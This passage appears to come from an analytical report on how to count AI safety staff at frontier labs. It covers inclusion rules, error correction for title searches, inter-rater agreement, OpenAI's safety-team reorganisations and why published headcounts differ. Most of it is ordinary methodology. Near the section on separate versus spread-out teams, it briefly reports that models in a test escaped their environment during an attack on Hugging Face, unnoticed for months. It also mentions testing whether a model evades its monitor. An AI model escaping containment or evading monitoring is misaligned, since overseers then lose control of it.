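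The occupation totals add up to about 519,000 AI developers in the United States in March 2026. CSET's older definition, which included everyone in selected occupations, would have given nearly 28 million, about 54 times as many. Almost all of the gap comes from changing the definition, since no plausible classifier error could account for a difference that large.

### A matrix for safety researchers

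CSET's method identifies AI developers, not safety staff. At a lab, it would include most people who make models more capable and might exclude someone who studies how governments should regulate AI. But its table is easy to adapt to a narrow count of safety researchers by asking whether the work is mainly meant to reduce severe or existential risks from AI, and whether the person designs or directs research.

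| Mainly meant to reduce severe risk? | Designs or directs research: yes | Designs or directs research: maybe | Designs or directs research: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Include | Include as doubtful | Exclude |
| Maybe | Include as doubtful | Exclude | Exclude |
| No | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

CSET's table includes a clear contributor who has no AI skills, but the adapted table excludes a safety worker who does no research, who belongs instead in a broad count of safety staff. The adapted table also keeps doubtful cases separate, so that an analyst can publish figures with and without them.

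Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* posting is easy to classify with the table because the job involves running experiments to understand and steer powerful AI systems. Its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* posting is harder. The analyst does the routine work of running evaluations before a model's release, but also coordinates the creation of new evaluations and thinks about how to keep them informative. The evaluations check whether models meet safety and policy standards, which could cover both severe and minor harms.

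| Company | Job | Mainly severe risk? | Research? | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Yes | Yes | Include |
| OpenAI | Pretraining Safety | Yes | Yes | Include |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety | Yes | Yes | Include |
| Anthropic | ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards | Maybe | Yes | Doubtful |
| Anthropic | Model Evaluations | Maybe | Yes | Doubtful |
| Anthropic | Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations | Maybe | Maybe | Exclude |
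| Anthropic | Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety | No | No | Exclude |
| OpenAI | Environmental Health & Safety Lead | No | No | Exclude |

Some of these answers are debatable. OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team aims to build "safer, more capable base models", so a sceptic could answer "maybe" on risk. But nearly all the listed duties are about safety, which seems better evidence than a phrase in the team's introduction. OpenAI's Agent Safety team also wants to preserve agents' ability to act effectively, but its stated purpose is to make severe unintended outcomes less likely. The engineer in Anthropic's Safeguards team works on everything from single policy violations to coordinated cyberattacks, so an outsider probably can't give a firmer answer than "maybe".

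If each job had one person in it, the narrow count would be between three and five. Searching the titles for "safety", "safeguards" or "alignment" would return seven people, at most four of whom belong in the count, and would miss the model evaluator. These eight jobs aren't a random sample, so the error rate here doesn't apply to a whole lab.

### Correcting a count for errors

A count can be roughly right even when many of the names in it are wrong. A hypothetical lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 200 are safety researchers. A title search finds 70% of the researchers, or 140 people, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,800 staff, or 96 people. The search returns 236 names, only 18% more than the true number, but 41% of those names are wrong.

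The two kinds of error partly cancel here, but there is no reason to expect this elsewhere. At the same error rates, if the lab doubled its safety researchers to 400 and kept 5,000 staff, the search would return 372 names (280 + 92), a rise of only 58%. If it instead kept 200 safety researchers and hired 5,000 people for other jobs, the search would return 336 names, and an outsider might think the safety staff had grown by 100.

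An analyst who knows the error rates can recover the true number. Let *p* be the true share of safety researchers, *r* the recall, *f* the false-positive rate (the share of other staff whom the search wrongly flags) and *q* the share of all staff whom it flags. The flagged staff consist of the safety researchers it finds and the other people it flags by mistake:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*

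Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *r* − *f* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The true share is the flagged share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the recall minus the false-positive rate. Here the flagged share is 236 / 5,000, or 4.72%, so the true share is (4.72 − 2) / (70 − 2) = 4%, or 200 people.

Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails if the test's recall equals its false-positive rate, because the test is then just as likely to flag a healthy person as a sick one.

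The corrected estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate because safety researchers are a small minority. Assuming a rate of 1% instead of 2% would raise the estimate to about 270 safety researchers, while assuming 3% would lower it to about 128. At 4.72%, the estimate would be zero because false positives alone could account for all 236 names.

Checking a small sample won't give a precise false-positive rate. If the analyst checked 500 random staff who aren't safety researchers, about ten would be wrongly flagged. Chance alone would leave the estimated rate uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points either way, enough to cover almost all of the range from 128 to 270 and some values outside it. The rate may also differ between kinds of staff. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machines, corrects easy and hard groups of cases separately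 and tries a range of false-positive rates for each. An analyst could similarly separate a lab's engineers and researchers from its sales and office staff.

Checking all 236 names is often better. After removing the 96 mistakes, the analyst has 140 confirmed safety researchers and needs only the recall to estimate the total, which is 140 / 0.7 = 200. If the recall were 60% or 80%, the estimate would be 233 or 175, a much narrower range. To estimate the recall, the analyst could find safety researchers another way, such as from author lists, and check what share of them the title search also found. That estimate would be too high if safety researchers who publish are more likely than others to have clear titles.

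### Agreement between analysts

Two people may disagree about who counts as a safety researcher. In double coding, two analysts classify the same staff separately, using the same written rule and evidence, then compare their answers. Disagreements show which parts of the rule are unclear. The analysts can then revise the rule or ask a third person to settle the remaining cases.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of people whom both analysts classified the same way. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common, because two people who say "no" to nearly everyone will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

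kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each classify 100 people. They agree that 15 are safety researchers and 75 are not, and each analyst includes 5 people whom the other excludes. The observed agreement is 90%. Each analyst includes 20% of the people, so by chance they would both include a person 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both exclude a person 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

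Opinions differ on whether a score of 0.69 is good. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, describes two common scales. The score is "substantial" agreement on one but only "moderate" on the other, so the number is more informative than either label.

Safety researchers are usually fewer than one in five people, which makes high percentage agreement easier to reach. If the analysts agree on 2 safety researchers and 90 other staff, and each includes 4 people whom the other excludes, their agreement rises to 92% but kappa falls to 0.29. Both would report 6 safety researchers. Anyone who compared only these totals would miss that the analysts agreed on just 2 of the 10 people whom at least one of them included.

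Real studies show the same pattern. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of expert judgements on reviews of scientific papers, reports 85.8% agreement on whether points in the reviews were correct, but a kappa of only 0.28. Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided data and was 0.82 for those judgements. In the example with 6 safety researchers each, AC1 would be about 0.91, which seems far too high for analysts who disagree about most of the people they include. For a rare group, it's best to publish the overlap between the two lists as well.

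In Silva's results, two language models agreed closely on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper or only a side note, but kappa was 0.46. The drop is partly due to lopsided data, since 77% of the papers passed. Deciding whether safety is the main purpose of someone's job is a similar judgement, so analysts will probably disagree about it more than about whether the job involves safety.

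Two analysts can also agree and both be wrong. If both rely on LinkedIn titles, they could have a kappa of 1 and still leave out everyone titled "member of technical staff". Silva had a person review the cases where the two models disagreed, and the person sided with the study's main model on 96 of 131 labels. Reviewing disagreements can't catch mistakes that both models made, so an analyst should also check a random sample of the people whose labels matched.

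## What happens to the count when safety teams are reorganised

A team rule counts the members of every safety unit, so its count can change whenever a company reorganises. Suppose a lab has a 12-person alignment team whose members all work full-time on safety. The table shows three counts after various changes. The duties count includes anyone who spends more than half their time on safety.

| Change | Team count | Duties count | FTE count |
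|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The team closes and its members continue the same work elsewhere | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A 30-person reliability team, which does no safety work, joins the safety department | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| The team stays open but spends three quarters of its time on a product launch | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| The team closes and its members spend 40% of their time on safety in new teams | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

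The team count more than triples or falls to zero while everyone does the same work as before. It also stays at 12 when most of the safety work stops. OpenAI's reorganisations of its safety staff provide real examples of most of these problems.

### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

In December 2023 OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, according to *Openai split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness on assessing models for danger. The increase from one team to three doesn't show whether OpenAI had more safety staff. If the company had swapped ten account investigators for ten superalignment researchers, a narrow count would have risen by ten while a broad count stayed the same.

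At least two of the three teams also seem to be older than that news. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) dates Superalignment to July 2023 and Preparedness to October. An analyst who recorded both as new in December would date the growth too late.

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would integrate the group into its wider research. A count based on team membership loses everyone in the group at that point, while a count based on duties loses only the people who left the company or changed their work. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed could continue similar projects, and Kolter testified in 2026 that other teams do some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, but neither said that all of it had continued.

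Suppose Superalignment had 20 full-time members, of whom 5 resigned, 9 continued their research in other teams, and 6 could spend only a third of their time on that research. The team count would fall from 20 to 0 and the duties count from 20 to 9. The FTE count would fall from 20 to 11, because the last 6 would together still contribute 2 FTEs.

When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, its members moved to other departments, according to Obsolete. A count based on team membership would overstate the loss of safety work, since some members were economists. The staff who studied how to govern advanced AI are harder to classify, because a count based on duties would still include them only if that research remained part of their jobs.

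OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it the successor to Superalignment. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reports that OpenAI reassigned the team's six or seven members to similar work, without saying where they went. A team count would fall by that many people, about 3% of the 200 safety staff Kolter described three months later. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the duties and FTE counts would hardly change.

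A team of six or seven people is small enough for an analyst to trace each member through profiles and papers, and record who kept the same work, who changed it, who left, and who can't be found. This is more informative than comparing the company's totals before and after the reorganisation, because new hires can hide the loss of experienced staff. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would still be hard to classify. He became OpenAI's "chief futurist", a title that may or may not involve research on severe risks, and resigned in July.

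### The move into research in July 2026

OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026, when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Glaese became vice-president of research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW.

Changing who the teams report to doesn't by itself change the teams, their duties or their FTE count, but it does create a problem for counts by department. If Glaese also manages people who make models more capable, counting everyone under her would include them, so the analyst has to count the individual teams instead.

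The work may change later even if the teams don't. Gizmodo reports that Chen also said OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. Suppose ten evaluators each work 46 weeks a year, and checking a model before release takes 20 weeks of one person's time. With four releases a year, the checks take 80 of their 460 working weeks and leave time for about 8.3 FTEs of research. With ten releases, the checks take 200 weeks and leave about 5.7. An FTE count of research would show this drop, but the team count would stay at ten, as would a count of people who mainly do research if the evaluators share the checks equally.

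### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Calcalist's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the team's work among existing groups, with different teams responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for its original article and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added OpenAI's denial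 to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but otherwise left the article unchanged, and noted on 18 August that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that OpenAI gave senior staff responsibility for separate risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Both could be describing the same arrangement if the specialists work in several groups that all report to Jain. OpenAI would then be using "team" to mean people with a shared purpose, and the Financial Times to mean a unit with its own head.

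OpenAI's earlier statements make this more plausible. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work, including those for evaluations and safety mitigations. But Kolter listed a Preparedness team in May 2026. According to TNW, Heidecke's job in Safety Systems also covered preparedness evaluations. An analyst who added up the two teams' members could therefore have missed some of the people doing this work or counted others twice.

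A count by team loses the whole Preparedness team if the Financial Times is right, but at most Scandinaro if OpenAI is right. A count by duties might be almost the same in either case, because TNW found no sign that anyone had lost their job. Engadget mentions "staff cuts", but its correction says only the leadership changed. Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself, which is a severe risk, so a narrow count could still include him if the job is research.

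The FTE count is the hardest to determine. If 20 specialists moved into other groups and each spent a fifth of the week on those groups' ordinary work, the duties count would stay at 20 but the FTE count would fall to 16. An organisation chart would show whether Preparedness still exists as a unit, but finding out whether OpenAI had cut back on the work would require comparing what its staff did in June and in September.

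Earlier leadership changes also show how a title search can go wrong. Aleksander Mądry, who set up Preparedness, moved to another research role in 2024 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a team building healthcare applications. His LinkedIn profile then described him as "Former Head of Preparedness at OpenAI", according to Obsolete. A search for "preparedness" would still have found him after he left the job, unless it excluded "former".

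### The spread of safety work at Google

At Google DeepMind, frontier safety work has spread from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team to many other teams across Google, and the original team has not closed. Shah and Farquhar write that their team contributes "less centrally" to developing mitigations, the measures that reduce a model's risks. Someone who counted only their team would miss much of the growth they describe.

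Counting every member of every team involved would be even worse. Suppose the original team has 15 members, all working full-time on frontier safety, and 40 people across ten other teams of 30 spend a fifth of their time on it. Counting all 11 teams gives 315. A duties count still gives 15, because none of the other 40 spends most of the week on safety. The FTE count is 23 (15 + 40 × 0.2), up from 15 before the work spread.

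Comparisons between Google and OpenAI that use team lists may be misleading. A team list exaggerates the loss when OpenAI closes a safety team whose members continue their work, and it omits part-time safety work that Google adds in other teams. OpenAI could appear to be cutting its safety staff and Google to be keeping its own constant, even if safety work was growing at both.

Shah and Farquhar don't give staff numbers, so readers can't tell from their account how large the increase was. They also have an interest in presenting their team's work as influential. But they name research by partner teams on manipulation and cyberattacks, which is decent evidence that the work has spread. An analyst could start with the people who wrote those papers and ask how much of their time goes to safety.

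### Separate teams or spread-out staff

A separate team makes it easier to identify who is responsible. TNW argues that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could once point to a named team that decided whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. Under the arrangement the Financial Times described, senior people in teams that also ship products would make that decision. OpenAI has since said that its risk leaders report to Jain, which partly addresses this complaint, though outsiders still can't easily tell who would stop a launch.

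A safety team's independence also matters. According to TNW, critics of the July move argue that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay or block a product. An evaluator whose manager has promised a model by a certain date has a reason not to report a problem just before it. Giving the evaluator a separate manager doesn't remove that pressure, since both managers eventually answer to the same chief executive, but it makes the disagreement harder to hide.

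A separate team can also protect researchers' time for long-term work. An alignment researcher on a product team will sometimes have to choose between an experiment that might matter in three years and a fault that customers are complaining about today. Constantin quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", and at a company like that the researcher will probably have to work on the fault.

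But a dedicated team may still not get what it needs. Leike said that Superalignment was sometimes "struggling for compute", according to Bloomberg, and Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Still, the broken promise was easier to notice because OpenAI had made it to a particular team. If the company had promised 20% of its computing power to "safety" in general, it could have counted almost any experiment that made a model behave better.

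The case for spreading the work is that safety staff need to be close to the models. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that its members may not understand the systems as well as the engineers who build them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly defended the company's restructuring as creating "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development, according to Calcalist. The argument is strongest for safeguards that have to run inside a product and weaker for deciding whether the product is safe enough to release, since the people who built it have the most to lose from a delay.

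Recent events at OpenAI don't settle the argument. The attack on Hugging Face happened while Preparedness was still a named team, and nobody noticed for months that the models had escaped their test environment, according to TNW. So a separate team wasn't enough to prevent a serious failure, though containing models during tests may not have been its job. In early August, after the reported reorganisation, OpenAI slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, so the company could still act on a warning. But OpenAI didn't say who made the decision, and the same specialists may have been measuring the same risks as before.

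A company can also do both, as Google does by keeping a core team while others take on parts of the work. This seems better than either extreme. Robinson calls for layers of backup so that no single mistake leads to disaster, which also suggests having one engineer build a monitor into the product and someone on another team check that it works. Both belong in a count of safety staff, but an outsider is much more likely to find the one who checks the monitor.

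### When safety is everyone's job

Some companies go further and say that everybody shares the responsibility. After OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026, a spokesperson said that AI ethics, which overlaps with safety, "doesn't live with one owner or team", according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no replacement for her.

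Bakalar, whose job was to lead the ethics work, had also called ethics "everyone's responsibility". The claim is much more convincing when someone has that job, because engineers can think about ethics every day and still need someone with the time to study a difficult question and notice when nobody else has.

If safety were literally everyone's job, all of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees would be in the headcount. An FTE count avoids this, but only if the analyst knows how much of their time employees spend on safety. Without a measurement, the analyst would have to guess. A guess of 1% per employee would add 45 FTEs, and a guess of 5% would add 225, more than the 200 dedicated staff Kolter described.

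An analyst could reasonably count part of someone's time as safety work if the company assigned them a specific safety task and there is some evidence that they did it. For example, a product engineer might be responsible for keeping a misuse detector running and have a record of changes to its software. Signing a general safety policy isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the engineer did anything differently afterwards.

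It also matters whether the safety task took time from other work. If an engineer spends two days a week testing whether the model evades its monitor, and the team plans for two fewer days of product work, crediting 0.4 FTE is reasonable. Plans like these are better evidence than a manager's year-end guess.

The company could also ask staff to record their work in randomly chosen weeks. This would probably be more accurate than asking them to estimate a yearly percentage, since people may exaggerate work that their employer has just praised. Suppose 1,000 engineers say they spend an average of 6% of their time on safety, but the true figure is 3%. The survey result would be 60 FTEs instead of 30, even though the average error was about an hour a week per person.

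Asking people about their colleagues would be less reliable. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never tell who was working on safety procedures because information about them was so compartmentalised. If an insider couldn't tell, an outsider has little chance of estimating everyone's share without the company's help.

The OECD's 10% minimum for research staff would keep very small contributions out of the count. An engineer whose only safety work is a one-hour weekly meeting spends 2.5% of a 40-hour week on safety, and so would add nothing. But the rule can also exclude a lot of real work. If 400 engineers each spent 5% of their time on safety, it would exclude all 20 FTEs.

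It's better to publish documented and claimed time separately. Suppose a lab has 60 full-time safety staff, 20 engineers with good evidence that they spend half their time on safety, and 400 others who, according to the company, spend 5% of their time on it. The documented total is 70 full-time equivalents (60 + 20 × 0.5), and accepting the company's claim would raise it to 90. If the lab later closed its safety teams and said that everyone would share the work, the documented total would fall unless the lab could show who had taken on that work.

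## Why published headcounts differ several-fold

Published counts of safety staff at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200. Different definitions can produce a gap that large without anyone miscounting. CSET's total for American AI developers, for example, fell from nearly 28 million to 519,000 mostly because of a new definition. But the counts of safety staff also come from different years, and some of the people who made them have explained very little about their methods.

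Besides Kokotajlo, Kolter and Olson, at least three others have published figures. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, gave a range for the size of the company's safety teams in 2024. Stephen McAleese estimated the number of full-time equivalents at several labs in 2025, as part of a tally of the whole field on the Effective Altruism Forum. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, gives upper limits on the safety team's share of staff at five companies.

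| Who counted | Date | Figure | Who is included | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2024 | OpenAI: about 16 people, down from about 30 | Staff working on AGI safety | A former employee's knowledge |
| Shah | 2024 | Google DeepMind: 30 to 50 people | AGI alignment and frontier safety teams | A current employee's knowledge |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Anthropic: 40 FTEs; Google DeepMind: 30; OpenAI: 15 | Teams working full-time on technical safety | Websites, LinkedIn, published work and intuition |
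| Arb Research | 2025 | Under 5% of staff at the highest of five labs, under 1% at the lowest | The "safety team" | Public information |
| Olson | March 2026 | Four labs: about 373 people | Full-time safety staff, not defined further | Not disclosed |
| Kolter | May 2026 | OpenAI: about 200 people | Groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations | A board member's testimony |

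Kolter's number comes from Lopatto and Field (2026), two Verge reporters who covered the trial live. It isn't clear whether he added up the groups he described or gave a rough figure for the whole company. A transcript of the testimony might show which he did.

Olson's number is less certain. The column's opening suggests only that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The figures of 373 and 11,000 come from a summary by Mentat, which notes that the originals are behind Bloomberg's paywall and that Olson's counting method is undisclosed. No other published source seems to confirm the figures, so they could be wrong for reasons unrelated to how Olson defined safety.

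Kokotajlo and Kolter both had inside knowledge of OpenAI, but each also had a reason to prefer his own definition. Kokotajlo thought the company was neglecting the dangers of AGI, and Kolter sits on the board of the company he was describing in court. OpenAI responded to Kokotajlo's claims in a statement to Goldman, in which it praised its safety record but gave no headcount.

### Gaps that come from definitions

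Google DeepMind in 2024 is the clearest case, because one well-informed person gave both ends of the range. When a reader asked how large the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams were, Shah replied that it depended a lot on where one drew the boundaries, and that anything from 30 to 50 was defensible. The higher figure is two thirds larger than the lower, and better evidence wouldn't have closed the gap, because Shah presumably knew who worked there and what they did.

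Both figures leave out people working on present-day safety and on adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone deliberately tries to make it fail). Including them would have raised the count, though Shah didn't say by how much.

Many of the people in Kolter's 200 would fall outside Shah's boundaries, because guardrails, the Model Spec and investigations mostly concern models that people already use. Even OpenAI's alignment team, the group on Kolter's list that sounds closest to Kokotajlo's definition, may not match it. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, the team helps train models in ways that "align with human values", which could mean research on controlling superhuman AI, ordinary post-training, or both.

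Counting post-training staff could change a total more than counting any other group. Arb Research estimates that post-training teams across the industry put more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" into what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its output. That is more than all the safety staff Olson counted at four labs, and adding it to McAleese's worldwide estimate of about 600 FTEs for technical AI safety would nearly double that total. The qualifier "in some sense" matters because much of the same effort goes into making chatbots more useful.

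McAleese also counted technical and non-technical work separately. His non-technical list has 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adding them raises OpenAI's total from 15 to 25 and Google DeepMind's from 30 to 40. Anthropic isn't on that list, so its total stays at 40, even though it surely employs some people who work on governance.

A stated definition doesn't help much if the people counting don't follow it. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future systems from having large unintended bad effects, and says it ignores misuse and policy. But its lists of safety teams include Trust and Safety at Anthropic and a group at Google DeepMind whose work covers banning accounts. Arb Research doesn't explain which of these teams its percentages include, so a limit of 5% could apply to a narrow group or a fairly broad one.

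### Gaps that come from dates

Kokotajlo's counts of 30 and 16 use the same definition, so the difference between them is a change over time. Readers can partly check this decline against Goldman, who names ten people who left, including Sutskever and Leike. If all ten were among the original 30, four other departures are unnamed, and Kokotajlo could be one of those four.

However, the 16 are the people who remained from an earlier group, and may not include everyone working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024. If the company had hired five new AGI safety researchers that summer, the full count would have been about 21, but Kokotajlo would still have been right that about 16 were "left" out of 30. His figure is therefore better for measuring how many people OpenAI lost than as a starting point for measuring growth.

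Google DeepMind's teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 before Shah's reply, so by then they were 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37). If they had 30 to 50 people at the time of the reply, they had 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. Someone who compared the narrow figure for early 2023 (16) with the broad figure for 2024 (50) would conclude that the teams had tripled.

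Shah said that the growth rates used one arbitrary boundary and that other boundaries would probably give similar rates. That seems reasonable if the borderline groups were growing about as fast as the core ones. It would be wrong for a lab that hired mostly in one borderline group, such as safeguards engineers.

Growth can't explain most of the gap at OpenAI. If the AGI safety staff had doubled every year from Kokotajlo's 16, it would have reached about 54 by Kolter's testimony 21 months later (16 × 2^1.75). Starting from 30 instead, to allow for hires that Kokotajlo may have left out, gives about 101. Even these generous assumptions produce only a quarter to a half of Kolter's 200. At Google DeepMind's 2023 growth rate, 16 people would have become about 28.

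The gap between McAleese's 15 and Kolter's 200 is even harder to attribute to hiring, because the two figures are only about eight months apart. For hiring to explain it, OpenAI's safety staff would have had to double roughly every two months. Unless one of the numbers is badly wrong, most of the difference must come from whom each man counted.

The date of a count also matters because the groups change. Anyone trying to repeat Kolter's count during the dispute over Preparedness that TNW covered in August 2026 would have had trouble matching his list.

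### Gaps that the published evidence can't explain

McAleese's figure for Google DeepMind is hard to reconcile with Shah's. McAleese gave 30 FTEs for September 2025, the bottom of the range Shah had given the year before for teams that were growing quickly. One reader thought the safety team had more than 40 people by then. Another was surprised that the figures for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small.

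McAleese replied that he had looked at the labs' research agendas and published work, and had tried to include teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could have underestimated headcounts at fast-growing companies. He added that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which would raise the true number of full-time equivalents.

These replies are sensible, but they don't identify the missing people. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations and then visited their websites himself. He estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and described the final figure as an intuitive guess. The ten or more missing people at Google DeepMind could be new hires, part-time contributors, members of teams he excluded, or people he didn't find, and nobody can tell which without a list of names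 or teams.

A third reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for earlier years kept rising. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his 2016 figure was above 100. The reader suspected that McAleese was finding people years late, and that the true current number might be 1.5 to 2 times his estimate. The same multiplier would give about 23 to 30 FTEs at OpenAI, 45 to 60 at Google DeepMind and 60 to 80 at Anthropic.

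But part of the rise came from a change of method. McAleese first assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from one person, and later assumed that it had always been its current size. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese agreed that his estimate for 2015 was too high for this reason. The rising estimates are still some evidence that he was missing people, but not enough to justify doubling his figures.

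McAleese's estimate of 15 for OpenAI is close to Kokotajlo's 16, but the match may be a coincidence. Kokotajlo counted the people who were left from an earlier group, while McAleese estimated full-time equivalents a year later. McAleese may also have seen the news coverage of Kokotajlo's figure, in which case the two estimates aren't independent.

Arb Research's limits are also hard to reconcile with Kolter's number. They are 5%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 1% of staff, apparently for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI in that order. For OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, 3% is 135, well short of Kolter's 200. Yet Arb Research and Kolter list nearly the same OpenAI safety teams, except that Kolter added investigations. OpenAI may employ many investigators or may have hired quickly in early 2026, or Arb Research may have set its limit too low. The last explanation is plausible because Arb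 Research says it spent only about two hours on each entry in the survey.

No insider seems to have published a headcount for Anthropic. McAleese's estimate of 40 FTEs is the most direct. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, so 40 would leave about three people for each, which seems low for a list that includes Trust and Safety. If Anthropic did have about 2,000 staff, as in the title of Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), Arb Research's limit of 5% would allow almost 100.

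Olson's total suggests an even higher number for Anthropic. Mentat mentions roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's 373 included those figures, about 170 people would remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If Google DeepMind had 50, the top of Shah's range, Anthropic would have about 120. That is 6% of 2,000 employees and slightly above Arb Research's limit.

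Estimates for Anthropic therefore range from 40 to perhaps 120, and the gap could have many causes. Olson may have used a broader definition than McAleese, Anthropic may have hired quickly in the six months between the two counts, or Google DeepMind may have had many more than 50 safety researchers. Anthropic could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing the size of each team on a single date.

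### One invented lab

Real counts differ in definition, date and evidence at the same time, so this example uses an imaginary lab where only the definition changes. The lab has 4,500 staff, including 1,200 research staff, and an analyst knows exactly what each person does. The table starts with the group that nearly everyone would include and adds one group at a time.

| Group added | People | Running total | Share of all 4,500 staff | Total divided by 1,200 research staff |
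|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 60 | 60 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Evaluation and red-team researchers | 40 | 100 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Post-training staff with alignment titles | 50 | 150 | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Safeguards engineers | 70 | 220 | 4.9% | 18.3% |
| Trust and safety | 120 | 340 | 7.6% | 28.3% |
| Policy | 50 | 390 | 8.7% | 32.5% |
| Security | 110 | 500 | 11.1% | 41.7% |

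The total rises from 60 to 500, more than eightfold, although nobody has joined, left or changed jobs. A critic could accurately write that one employee in 75 works on safety, and the company could reply, just as accurately, that one in nine does.

The trust and safety group and the security group account for 230 of the 440 people added after the first row. An analyst with time to settle only a few doubtful cases should start with these two, since wrongly including or excluding either one changes the total by more than 100.

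Including or excluding one small team can change a narrow count substantially. Adding the 40 evaluation and red-team researchers to a count of 60 raises it by two thirds, the same proportional increase as from Shah's 30 to 50.

Some analysts would add the groups in a different order. If alignment and interpretability researchers are always included and each of the other six groups can be in or out, there are 64 possible inclusion rules (2^6), some of which produce the same total. One analyst might start with the 60 alignment and interpretability researchers and add evaluators (40), post-training staff (50) and safeguards engineers (70). Another might start with the same 60 and add evaluators (40) and trust and safety staff (120). Both would get 220, but only 100 people would appear in both counts.

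Agreement between published counts therefore doesn't prove that they are right. Trends are hard to read for the same reason. If the first analyst published 220 one year and the second published 220 the next, readers would think nothing had changed, even if the lab had closed its whole safeguards group in between.

Counting FTEs instead of heads narrows the range somewhat. Suppose post-training staff spend 40% of their time on safety, policy staff 30% and security staff 20%, while everyone else in the table works on safety full-time. The broadest total falls from 500 people to 347 FTEs (60 + 40 + 20 + 70 + 120 + 15 + 22). The narrowest stays at 60, so the range shrinks from more than eightfold to a little under sixfold.

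The invented lab is about the size of OpenAI in mid-2026, and Kolter's 200 would fit between its third and fourth rows. A change of definition can multiply a count by eight without any hiring, which makes it easier to believe that Kokotajlo and Kolter were both roughly right, though their figures differ about twelvefold. Because all the group sizes in the table are made up, they don't show how many people work in each of OpenAI's groups.

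### Dividing by research staff

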